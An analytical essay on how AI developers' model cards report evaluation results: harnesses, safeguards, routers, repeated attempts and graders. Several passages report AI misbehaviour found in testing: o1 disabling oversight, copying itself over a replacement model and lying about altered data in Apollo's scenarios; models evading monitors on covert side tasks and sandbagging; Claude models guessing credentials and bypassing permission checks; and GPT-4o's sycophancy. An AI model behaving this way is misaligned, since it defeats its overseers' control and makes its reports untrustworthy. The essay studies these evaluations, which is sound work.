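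Anthropic also repeated part of its automated alignment audit on Fable with the classifiers and fallbacks in place. It found minor regressions on several measures, because some conversations continued with a less well-aligned model. So "similar" was a fair description, but the Mythos results made Fable look slightly better aligned than it was.

The safeguards may affect legitimate work too. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of technical tasks done through a command line, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The standard error for each was about two points, so the gap is probably real. Anthropic's summary table gives both scores for this test but puts the two configurations under a single column heading.

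Anthropic's product page for the next version, *Claude Fable 5.2*, states that scores are with safeguards on unless noted, and it marks the exceptions in small labels. In the column headed "Fable 5.2", the scores for cybersecurity and protein design belong to Mythos 5.2, including 76.3% on a test of cyberattack scenarios. The page also states that an Opus model will answer many queries on those subjects. A reader who missed the labels would think the public product has abilities that its safeguards are meant to withhold.

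### Small changes from an earlier model

A developer that has studied one model thoroughly might not repeat all the work for the next. Under Anthropic's policy, the company regularly publishes a Risk Report that covers all its models together, and the card for each new model describes how that model changes the assessment. The August 2026 report covers the company's models and actions up to 15 July.

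In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic wrote that the report's main argument about misalignment still largely applied, and updated the report's numbered claims where necessary. One claim is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. Mythos 5.1's results on LinuxArena, which tests whether a model can complete a hidden side task without a monitoring model noticing, are some evidence against this. It succeeded 1.6 to 2.1 times as often as Mythos Preview, a model from April.

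Anthropic replied that its monitoring had improved as well. At its best, Mythos Preview had evaded the monitor then in use in 15% of trials. Mythos 5.1 evaded the newer monitor in 22% of trials without a separate reasoning stage and 13.9% with one. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not significantly better at undermining the company's current oversight than Mythos Preview had been at undermining the oversight in place when it was released.

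One of the two rates rose by nearly half, and "not significantly" is a judgement about how much that matters. It is still reasonable to compare each model with the monitor that actually watches it, since both are part of the system. Anthropic also acknowledged that part of its evidence was weaker than for Mythos 5, because its staff had spent less time using the new model. Reusing an earlier argument in an update of this kind does not replace months of experience with the new model.

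The argument is simpler when the new model is less capable than the old one. In summaries published in October, Anthropic (2026) reasoned that because Claude Opus 5.5 does not reach the company's higher thresholds for chemical and biological weapons or for automated research, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which is less capable on most tests, doesn't either. On the company's combined index of capability, Sonnet scored 167.93 and Opus 169.12. For the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic relied on automated biology tests and did not use human experts or participants.

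This argument works as long as the ranking holds for the skills that matter, since an overall index could miss a model that is weak in general but strong at one dangerous task. Haiku 5.5 is well below Mythos 5.1 overall, yet it did better on part of a test that involves predicting the properties of RNA sequences. Anthropic pointed out that Haiku struggled to turn those predictions into new designs, and the argument depends on specific checks like this one.

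A ranking of models by capability is much weaker evidence of how they behave. On Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 7.1% chance of success against Haiku 5.5 and 1.0% against Opus 5.5. Anthropic noted that a less capable model can still act in ways its developer didn't intend, and it tested Haiku separately for that.

Small changes also add up. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the next card, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk of misalignment was still low, and agreed that the model had not crossed the higher biology threshold. But he expected a sudden jump with some future model and was not convinced that Anthropic's method would catch it in advance. He also asked what score would have been high enough to cross the threshold.

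If each release raises some dangerous ability by 10%, a developer could correctly judge every step to be minor even though the ability rises by 61% over five releases. Comparing each model with a fixed reference point helps, and Anthropic's comparison with Mythos Preview does this to some extent. A threshold set in advance helps more, because it doesn't change when the latest model becomes the new baseline.

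Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed its threshold for automated research partly because the company had not seen AI produce a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. Two months later, Mowshowitz cited a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. He disagreed with the company's decision that Mythos 5.2 was still below the threshold. When the estimated speedup is so close to a doubling, a finding that a new model is only slightly more capable than the last one no longer gives much reassurance.

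### Routers, instructions and safeguards that change after release

Once a model is public, its developer can change what users get without changing the model. When GPT-5 launched, ChatGPT used a router to send each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as users switching between models. People who reached their usage limit got smaller versions of both models.

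The card gives separate scores for the two main models. For requests about non-violent crime with a known jailbreak added, the fast model avoided unsafe output 93.4% of the time and the reasoning model 99.5%. If the router sent a fifth of such requests to the reasoning model, about 5.4% of the responses to them would be unsafe. If it later sent three-fifths, the figure would fall to 2.9%. Neither model's score alone would give ChatGPT's rate, which would change with the routing even while both scores remained correct.

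Developers can also rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that a product gives its model. Anthropic often tests its models both without a system prompt and with the one it uses on claude.ai, its chat service. In one test of political fairness, Anthropic measured how often the model acknowledged other points of view. Without a system prompt, Sonnet 5.5 did so 41.4% of the time, compared with 45.7% for the older Sonnet 5. With the claude.ai prompt, Sonnet 5.5 did so more often than Sonnet 5, at 60.2% compared with 52.9%. Since adding the prompt changed which model scored higher, a later edit to the prompt could change it again.

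System prompts don't always help. Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved appropriately throughout 93% of long conversations about elections when it had no system prompt, but only 87% on claude.ai.

Safeguards can change within days. Anthropic published the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. It soon changed a safeguard on frontier language model development so that the safeguard passed requests to an Opus model. In a revised card, Anthropic updated the description, removed a footnote about the alignment of models with the earlier safeguard, and marked some concerns about the model's welfare as applying only to the earlier version. These revisions matter because the old passages were accurate only for a product that no longer existed.

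### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The company kept the same name and, expecting the change to be subtle, did not announce it in advance. Users soon found that the model flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI later wrote that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

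On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. It started restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about a day later. As OpenAI noted in the GPT-5 card, system prompts are easy to change but affect a model's output less than further training does.

In its account of 2 May, OpenAI traced the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often like agreeable answers. The company believed that the changes together had weakened the main signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse.

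OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in a live trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers, which it later called the wrong decision.

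OpenAI had tested the new version rather than relying on an older version's scores, but it had not tested for the behaviour that changed. The live trial was closer to deployment because it used real users, but it measured whether they liked the answers, and a high approval rate may be a symptom of excessive flattery.

By August, OpenAI was scoring models for sycophancy on conversations resembling real use. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's fast model scored 0.052, where lower is better. Early live trials suggested that sycophantic responses had become 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The scores and the trials both indicate an improvement, which makes it more credible than either would alone. The results also show that GPT-4o still had plenty of room to improve after OpenAI withdrew the April version.

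### Anthropic's serving faults of August and September 2025

A model can also get worse for its users without being retrained. Three overlapping faults in Anthropic's infrastructure caused this in August and early September 2025, and the company explained them in a postmortem published on 17 September.

From 5 August, Anthropic's systems sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a forthcoming version with a much longer context window (the amount of text the model can handle at once). At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic balanced traffic increased the share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have later ones sent there too, so some people had repeated problems while others noticed nothing.

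The other two faults began in late August. A misconfiguration on some servers occasionally made the model choose words or characters it should almost never produce, such as Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an English answer. A change to the code that selects each next piece of text also exposed a bug in a compiler, the software that translates code for the chips. That bug sometimes discarded the most likely choice. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and thought it might have affected some other models.

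Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline that users were reporting. The company said this was partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake, so a test that grades only the final result can miss the mistake. The symptoms also varied between hardware platforms, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where users had seen problems. Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on its production systems.

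The launch scores for Sonnet 4 were still valid for its weights throughout August, but they did not describe what a user got from a faulty server. Rerunning the same tests on a healthy server would have confirmed the old scores and missed the problem, so where the tests are run matters as much as which version is tested.

### Dated names and change logs

Developers who build on a model can often request a fixed version of it. For example, gpt-4o-2024-08-06 refers to one snapshot of GPT-4o, while chatgpt-4o-latest referred to whatever version was in ChatGPT at the time. If a card gives the dated name, other people can test the same snapshot and customers can check whether the scores apply to the version they use. Anthropic lists the undated name claude-fable-5-2 for Fable 5.2. This distinguishes it from Fable 5.1, but customers can't tell from the name alone whether the weights behind it will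 stay the same.

Even a dated model name does not identify everything that can affect a model's results. Sonnet 4 had the identifier claude-sonnet-4-20250514 before, during and after the faults of August 2025. Such a name also leaves out settings. Anthropic changed a default for its latest models so that they reason before answering unless the tester explicitly turns this off. Gray Swan missed the change, so some results in earlier cards had the right model names but were labelled "without thinking" when the models could think. Anthropic disclosed and corrected the error in the Fable 5.1 card.

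A change log records what a developer has altered in a card since publication. The o1 card had none, so readers had to compare copies to find out which scores had changed. Some logged changes correct mistakes about versions. One day after publishing its card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed a quotation that had come from Claude Opus 4.6. Two days after publishing the Fable 5 card, Anthropic corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. The two are configurations of the same model, so a wrong label can lead readers to assume the wrong safeguards.

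In the first month after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI logged two changes that affect how much readers should conclude from its scores, though neither reported a new score. On 9 September, six days after publication, OpenAI clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training the model. This helps readers judge whether good results show general behaviour or only what the model had practised. OpenAI also added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

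The entry for the HealthBench correction of 22 September doesn't include the old figures or an explanation of what was wrong, so anyone who had cited the old figures would need a saved copy to see how much they changed. On the same day, OpenAI noted that it had updated some of the alignment tests, and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. This was a better way to handle a change of test, because it left the original results in place and kept readers from mistaking the new measurement for a change in the model.

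Other entries extend the card to new products. An appendix dated 22 September covers two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Another, dated 29 September, covers dots, which OpenAI describes as "always-on agents" powered by Astra. An agent that runs continuously has more time to make mistakes and more chances to encounter hostile material than a model answering one question. Astra's scores are therefore relevant to dots, but a claim about how dots will behave also needs tests of the agent as it runs.

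## How the test method changes the score

On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model and the games were the same, so knowing the exact checkpoint would not tell a reader which score to expect.

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that makes tests of machine reasoning, introduced the benchmark in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game shows the player a grid of coloured squares and gives no instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score depends on how many actions the model needs, compared with the median for people who completed the same level. A model that completes every level in no more actions than that median scores 100%.

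### Two harnesses for the same model

A game can take hundreds of actions, and the harness determines how much of its earlier reasoning the model still has when it chooses the next one. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model can write notes and choose which to keep, but it loses the private reasoning behind them. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed for long tasks. For Astra, it preserves the private reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. When the conversation gets too long, it also uses compaction, which replaces older material with a summary.

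Astra took good notes. It invented a compact shorthand for where objects were, what rules it had worked out and which moves it planned next. But the notes were a poor substitute for its full reasoning, especially at lower settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts. ARC Prize published the score and cost of each run:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
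|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

With the Standard harness, Astra's score fell from 62.7% at maximum effort to 17.5% at low effort. With the Provider Adapter, the highest and lowest scores were only 3.2 points apart. A likely reason is that a model without its earlier reasoning must work out much of the game again at every move, so its score depends heavily on how long it can think, while a model that keeps its reasoning does most of that work once. The benchmark also has almost no room above 98%, so it could not have shown much difference between the higher settings. With the Provider Adapter, the run without reasoning still cost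 35% more than the run at maximum effort.

Some of the pattern may be noise. With the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with low effort, and ARC Prize doesn't explain why. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize uses a single run for each result. The two headline scores also come from different effort settings, 62.7% from maximum and 99.9% from high. If both harnesses run at high effort, the gap is 45 points instead of 37.

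OpenAI had found a similar effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes the company's investigation of Sol's low scores. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans that had led to those moves. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began dropping the oldest messages, and Sol lost its record of early moves.

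OpenAI then ran the public games with retained reasoning and compaction, two settings in its API. Sol scored 38.3%, up from 13.3%, and produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the same scale, so the two settings raised Sol from just over a quarter of the average human score to about four-fifths.

### Which harness gives the right score

ARC Prize uses its two harnesses to measure different things. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, which makes it easier to compare models from different companies. ARC Prize also believes a future AI with general human-level abilities should be able to solve the games with that interface. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model performs with the tools its developer built for it.

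OpenAI argues that people comparing models should rely on tests that keep the model's earlier reasoning. It trains its models to use that reasoning, and both ChatGPT and Codex retain it. A harness that discards it tests the model in a condition that few of OpenAI's customers will encounter.

The case for a minimal interface is that a harness can contain much of the solution. The Decoder reported that in a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a handcrafted harness but 0% on an unfamiliar game. In April 2026, when the leading models were scoring below 1% on the benchmark's official test, ARC Prize built as much human knowledge as it could into a harness and scored 95.3% on the public games, according to its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. These high scores reflect the knowledge of the people who wrote the harnesses more than the abilities of the models.

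Unlike a harness made for the benchmark, OpenAI's two settings contain nothing about the games. In a reply to OpenAI quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet ruled out such harnesses but accepted general settings that any API user can turn on. He said that letting each company use its own settings creates "a potential parity issue" but is acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

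Using the same harness for every model isn't necessarily neutral. If one company trains its model to rely on retained reasoning and another doesn't, a harness that doesn't retain reasoning will handicap the first model more. The 99.9% score is better evidence of what OpenAI's customers will get. Both scores are useful for comparing companies, provided that the reader only compares scores produced by the same method.

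The results table in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares scores from different harnesses. It lists 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. A footnote discloses that Astra ran with OpenAI's own harness, but Sol's score comes from the official harness, which OpenAI had blamed for its low scores five weeks earlier. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness. If that harness has not changed much since July, the scores can be compared, and Astra's is still about eight times Sol's and twice Opus 5's. Astra probably deserves first place, but the table exaggerates its lead.

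The Provider Adapter doesn't exactly reproduce OpenAI's products. At launch, OpenAI was introducing an experimental Codex feature that lets Astra keep notes across context windows and search earlier ones, and it planned to make the feature the default within weeks. OpenAI's results come from its research environment or API, and it warned that they may differ slightly from ChatGPT's because the system prompts and tools are different.

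Confidence intervals don't cover these effects of the test method. When the US and UK AI safety institutes tested o1 before its release, they reported error bars but noted that these did not include how much the results might change with a different agent design (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Similarly, an interval of two points around Astra's 62.7% would not have indicated its score with the other harness.

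### Repeated attempts

OpenAI gave o1 12 attempts at each hacking challenge in its 2024 tests and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. Researchers call this measure pass@12, or pass@k for k attempts. If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it fails all k of them with probability (1 − p)^k. Therefore:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

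A model that solves a task 10% of the time in one try has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in twelve independent tries, since 1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 0.72. A reader who mistook 72% for the single-try success rate would overestimate that rate about sevenfold.

The formula applies to one task at a time. Because a benchmark contains easy and hard tasks, putting the average success rate into the formula gives too high an answer. Suppose a model solves half the tasks 20% of the time and never solves the others. Its average is 10%, but its pass@12 is about 47%, because extra attempts don't help with the tasks it can't do.

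Extra attempts can raise a score by much less than the simple formula gives. US AISI and UK AISI tested o1 on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, and reported that it solved an average of 35% with one attempt at each and 45% with ten. The formula assumes that all the challenges are equally hard and the attempts are independent, which would have put the score for ten attempts at nearly 99%. Instead, o1 failed 22 of the challenges every time and solved the other 18 in about 78% of attempts.

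A score for one number of attempts is hard to convert into a score for another. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 13% of professional-level challenges at pass@12, which counts a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds. Its success rate on a single attempt could have been nearly 13%, if it solved the same challenges almost every time, or only about 1%, if every challenge was equally hard. Finding the actual rate would require results for individual attempts.

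The number of attempts a test should allow depends on how the model will be used. Someone attacking a computer can usually tell whether an exploit worked and try again if it didn't, so allowing many attempts is realistic. A person who asks a chatbot about a symptom gets one answer and may not be able to tell whether it's correct, so the single-attempt score is more informative.

Developers don't always report both single-attempt and multiple-attempt scores. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can reconstruct how software works without its source code. OpenAI reported in its announcement that Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, compared with 55.9% and 68.7% for Sol. OpenAI's results table gives only the single-attempt scores, which are reasonable for comparing the models but understate what an attacker could do with either one over several attempts.

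Giving the attacker more attempts lowers a model's score on tests of resistance to attack. In its multi-turn jailbreak tests, OpenAI counts Astra as successful only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every attempt. Without the number of attempts, a defence score is therefore as hard to interpret as a capability score.

Choosing the best of several configurations is also a way of making repeated attempts. OpenAI's launch table gives the highest score across all levels of reasoning effort. This made little difference for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, where the six Provider Adapter runs averaged 98.3%. On a noisier test, the best of six runs could be well above what the model would score if tested again.

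### Graders and score adjustments

The grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, also affects the score. For open-ended questions, graders often use a list of points that a good answer should contain. A longer answer is more likely to include them, so a model can score higher by writing more, even if the answer is no more useful.

OpenAI corrects for this on HealthBench. In the Astra card, OpenAI makes no adjustment for answers of 2,000 characters, deducts points from longer ones and adds points to shorter ones. The adjustment works like this:

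adjusted score = raw score − c × (length − 2,000) / 500

The penalty c is 2.99 points for the main version of HealthBench, 3.92 for HealthBench Hard, 0.20 for HealthBench Consensus and 1.47 for HealthBench Professional, which covers uses by clinicians. On the main version, Astra's answers averaged 1,760 characters, so its score rose by about 1.4 points, from 56.9 to 58.3.

| Model on HealthBench | Raw score | Average length (characters) | Adjusted score |
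|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 58.7 | 2,285 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 1,760 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 1,764 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.4 | 1,930 | 55.8 |

Astra ranks third of the five models by raw score and first after the length adjustment. On HealthBench Professional, it ranks first by both measures, scoring 68.2 raw and 64.7 adjusted, so that result depends less on how OpenAI chose to treat length.

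OpenAI has a good reason to adjust the scores for length, because users and doctors may find unnecessarily long answers less useful. But some questions need a long answer, and the right penalty is a matter of judgement. OpenAI publishes the raw scores and average lengths next to the adjusted scores, so readers can undo the adjustment or apply a different one. Comparing an adjusted score with another company's raw score is misleading, even if both companies used the same questions.

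Mistakes in the test setup can change scores by as much as real differences between models do. In its launch announcement, OpenAI gave Astra 63.4% on HealthBench Professional, 2.9 points ahead of Sol. The corrected card gives 64.7%, a lead of 4.2 points. If the earlier figure came from the misconfigured tests that OpenAI later reran, the error understated Astra's lead by nearly a third.

The same table includes HealthBench Professional scores for Anthropic's models. OpenAI, a competitor, ran these tests itself and used its own model, GPT-5.4, as the grader. When Claude Fable 5.1 refused a question, OpenAI used Claude Opus 5 to answer it, so the 58.1% listed for Fable is a combined score for the two models.

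### Why a capability score is a lower bound

A model that fails to break into a test system might have succeeded with a better harness, better prompts or more attempts. A successful break-in does show that the model has the ability, which is why evaluators describe a capability score as a lower bound on what the model can do.

OpenAI wrote in the o1 system card that readers should see its test results as "a lower bound for potential risks". The company tried to test the "worst known case" by using extra training, scaffolding and prompting to bring out dangerous abilities, but other prompts, further training, longer runs or different scaffolds could reveal more. Tests with human participants might also miss the effects of using a model repeatedly for weeks or months.

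This caveat is more specific than the card's disclaimer that production figures may vary slightly, because it gives the direction of the error. However, OpenAI applied it to risk, which also depends on safeguards, who uses the model and what they want. These factors can make the risk from the whole product smaller than a capability score suggests, even if that score is too low.

A score is also a lower bound only if the successes are genuine. A model might remember the answer from its training data, or a grader might accept a wrong answer. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits, but OpenAI was concerned that it had already encountered the older software vulnerabilities in the test. On a new version that OpenAI built from vulnerabilities of the previous three months, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol's score fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The new problems may be harder, but the perfect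 score on the old ones is not reliable evidence that Astra can exploit every vulnerability of that kind.

METR's tests of o1 show how much a first result can understate a model's ability. The nonprofit gave an earlier checkpoint of o1 multi-step tasks in a virtual environment. With a simple scaffold, o1 appeared to do worse than a publicly available model. METR then adapted the scaffold, partly by having it choose among six options at each step. According to OpenAI's summary, o1 then performed comparably to people given two hours per task.

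With the adapted scaffold, o1 also did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model. A modest amount of work on o1's scaffold was enough to reverse their order. But Claude had the simple scaffold, so the comparison doesn't establish which model was more capable.

METR did not regard the improved result as a good upper bound on the model's ability. It judged that about 70% of the failures that remained with the new scaffold were probably spurious, caused by problems such as incorrect tool use rather than by a real limit on what the model could do. METR might have been able to fix some of these problems if it had known what tool formats OpenAI used in training. It also saw o1 succeed at a reasoning task that no public model had solved in its tests.

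The 70% figure indicates that there was a lot of room for improvement, but METR could not predict how much of it better scaffolding would recover. If a model fails 60 tasks out of 100 and 42 of those failures are spurious, fixing every spurious problem could raise its score from 40 to at most 82. The gain may be smaller because a model that gets past a formatting error may then fail at a harder step in the same task.

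METR had classified 152 failed GPT-4o runs in a similar way and attributed 68 to real limitations of the model. Another 78 were spurious failures that seemed easy to fix with general improvements, and the remaining six seemed to need task-specific changes. By this measure, o1's failures were a worse guide to its abilities than GPT-4o's, which is a problem for anyone who wants to test the newest model quickly before release.

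Two government institutes, US AISI and UK AISI, also found that their early version of o1 had problems calling tools and formatting its output. They changed their prompts and added ways to recover from errors, tried these changes on a small set of development tasks, and reran the full tests. They still warned that a version of o1 with better tool use might score higher on many of the evaluations. OpenAI, METR and the institutes all used different tests, so the weakness is unlikely to have come from just one harness. It probably lowered many of o1's pre-release scores.

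### What a safety decision needs

A model's test score is a lower bound on the best performance anyone could get from it after release, so the score can show that the model is dangerous but not that it's safe. If the score is above the level at which the ability becomes dangerous, the best performance is too, and the developer should act. If the score is below that level, the best performance could still be above or below it.

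Mowshowitz raised this objection to the o1 card in 2024. OpenAI could release o1 because it rated the model's risk as medium. That rating requires some confidence that the true risk is not high, but OpenAI supported it with tests that it described as a lower bound.

OpenAI responded in the card that releasing models gradually and monitoring how people use them would improve its understanding. That is sensible for problems that build up slowly or that the company can reverse, but it's a weak answer for a single catastrophic misuse, because the company might learn from the harm itself that the test scores were too low.

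Testers can bring out more of a model's abilities by giving it better tools, training it for the task, allowing more attempts, and reading its failed runs to find problems they can fix. If several skilled teams try this and the score stops rising, users are less likely to find a much better method. But testers can't try every prompt and scaffold, and users have more time. US AISI and UK AISI noted that they had limited time with o1 and that real users would probably find more ways to improve its performance. The institutes also spent much less on the model's attempts than it would cost to have a person do the same tasks.

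OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games to 38.3%, but other researchers got a much higher score from the same model. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached 95.35% with a harness that has Sol write the rules of each game as a program, check them against what happens and use the program to plan. They reran some games at a higher effort setting and kept the better score, so some of the gain came from repeated attempts.

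ARC Prize would not accept a harness built for the games as evidence of general intelligence, because people supplied part of the method. That objection matters much less for a safety decision, because an attacker can also build a harness for a particular kind of attack, and the harm to the victim is the same however much of the skill came from the attacker. A result can therefore be good evidence of what people could do with a model even if it is a poor measure of the model alone.

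Another approach is to give testers a model without refusal training. OpenAI did this with o1, using what it called pre-mitigation versions. These testers don't need the jailbreak that ordinary users would have to find before using a dangerous ability. As a precaution, OpenAI's advisory group also gave the version with safety training the same final risk ratings as the version without it.

This gives testers an advantage over most users, but it removes only one cause of failure. A model that doesn't refuse can still call a tool in the wrong format, as METR found with o1. The advantage disappears if the developer publishes the weights, because users can then train away the refusals themselves. They may also have months to improve the model further for a single purpose.

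A developer can also add a safety margin by estimating the largest improvement, m, that users could achieve after release, and treating the model as safe only if s + m is below T. OpenAI did this informally in 2024, when its advisory group looked more closely at results that were approaching a threshold as well as those that had crossed one. Past evidence can help set m. For example, METR found that its GPT-4o agents were less effective than people at turning a larger budget into better results, which suggests that more money alone would not have made them much more capable.

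The value of m can vary enormously, even for one model on one test. Changing Astra's harness added 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort. Sol's score rose 25 points with OpenAI's settings and 82 with the harness by Zeng and colleagues. A developer that set its margin after seeing only the 25-point gain would have made it far too small. If it used 82 points for every test, almost no capable model would pass.

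The most direct way to support an upper bound is to argue that the model lacks an ability it would need to cause the harm. A cyberattack, for example, might require the model to find a vulnerability, exploit it and move through a network unnoticed. If the model can't do one of these even when testers give it extra help, its score on the others matters less. This argument needs evidence that the missing step is necessary, that neither a person nor another tool could supply it, and that the model failed because it lacked the ability.

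OpenAI's o1 system card reports that Apollo Research found o1 sometimes schemed against its developers or users in artificial scenarios. According to the card, Apollo thought this was unlikely to lead to a catastrophe because o1 did not appear capable enough as an agent. But Apollo had not designed its tests to assess that risk directly. METR had tested o1 as an agent, but it declined to treat its result as a good upper bound on the model's ability. Neither organisation had therefore established the limit on o1's ability that Apollo's reassurance depended on.

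Reading a model's failed runs can help, but testers may mistake a limit of the harness for a limit of the model. In May 2026, ARC Prize examined recordings of GPT-5.5, which had scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* concluded that GPT-5.5 often came up with the right idea but didn't turn it into a plan and kept returning to other explanations. The cause could be weak reasoning, but a capable player might also behave this way if it forgot its plans at every move, which is the problem OpenAI later found with Sol. OpenAI did not publish a new GPT-5.5 result with reasoning retained, so it's still unclear how much of the diagnosis was correct.

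A model could also fail on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. In the Astra card, OpenAI reported that Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected when pushed to evade its monitors. This doesn't show that Astra does so without prompting, and OpenAI found it better aligned than Sol in other tests. But the result weakens any argument that a model lacks an ability because it failed a test. Testers would need separate evidence that the model was trying, and its written reasoning may not be enough.

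## Test inputs and conditions that differ from ordinary use

Evaluators often build tests to make a model misbehave, because serious misbehaviour is usually too rare in ordinary use to wait for. The resulting failure rates apply to situations the evaluators chose, and those rates alone cannot show how often the same situations will arise after release.

### Apollo's scheming tests

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave o1 a goal and told it to pursue that goal strongly. According to OpenAI's o1 system card, the model then worked alone on a command-line task, where it came across clear evidence that its goal conflicted with what its developer or user wanted. It could switch to the intended goal or pursue its own, either openly or in secret. Apollo designed the scenarios so that secrecy would work best.

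In one scenario, o1 read that someone was monitoring its actions and would shut it down if it acted on its goal. In another, it found memos about a new model that would replace it. In other scenarios, Apollo gave o1 a goal but left out the instruction to pursue it strongly.

| Behaviour | Told to pursue the goal strongly | Given the goal only |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to disable oversight | 5% | About 1% |
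| Tried to copy itself over the new model | 2% | 0% |
| Secretly altered data | 19% | 6% |
| Denied altering the data when asked about it afterwards | 99% of those cases | 95% of those cases |

OpenAI warned that these scenarios "are not necessarily representative of most typical deployment scenarios". The 5% figure doesn't mean that o1 would try to disable oversight in one out of every 20 sessions with users. A forecast needs two numbers:

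rate in deployment = how often the situation arises × how often the model misbehaves when it does

Apollo measured only how often the model tried to disable oversight once the situation arose, and only for its own version of that situation. If one session in 100,000 resembled the oversight scenario, a 5% rate would produce one attempt in two million sessions. But the situation would be common for a company that ran an agent all day with access to the software monitoring it and an instruction to let nothing get in its way.

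The rates still show that o1 could do these things without anyone asking it to, whereas GPT-4o did none of them in the same tests. Comparing the two columns also isolates the effect of one instruction, which roughly tripled the rate of data manipulation. Developers can word an agent's instructions more carefully, but that wouldn't remove the problem, because o1 still altered data in 6% of runs when it simply had a goal, as nearly every agent does.

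A more recent example shows how much rates can differ between tests that provoke misbehaviour and everyday use. In tests described in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave its models computer tasks behind a login screen but no password. Every production Claude model tried to guess or find credentials in every run. Yet when Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it caught the model working around safeguards and permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions. These figures cover different behaviours, and a completion is a single response rather than a whole run, so the ratio between them means little. Both can be true of the same model because people seldom give it a task that it can't do without unauthorised access.

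Averaging over many situations doesn't necessarily produce a realistic rate either. Anthropic's automated audit puts each model through about 4,100 investigations, and another model scores nearly all of them for every kind of misconduct, including kinds that had little chance of coming up. Adding a hundred conversations about personal finance would lower the average score for help with weapons without making the model safer. Anthropic therefore says the scores are mainly useful for comparing models.

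### The 0.17% deception figure

In the o1 card, OpenAI also reported a much lower rate, from a test in which it instructed GPT-4o to monitor a model's reasoning and answers for deception. The monitor flagged 0.17% of what OpenAI called "o1's responses", but the responses came from o1-preview. OpenAI used synthetic prompts instead of real ChatGPT conversations, although this rate looks more like a measurement of everyday behaviour.

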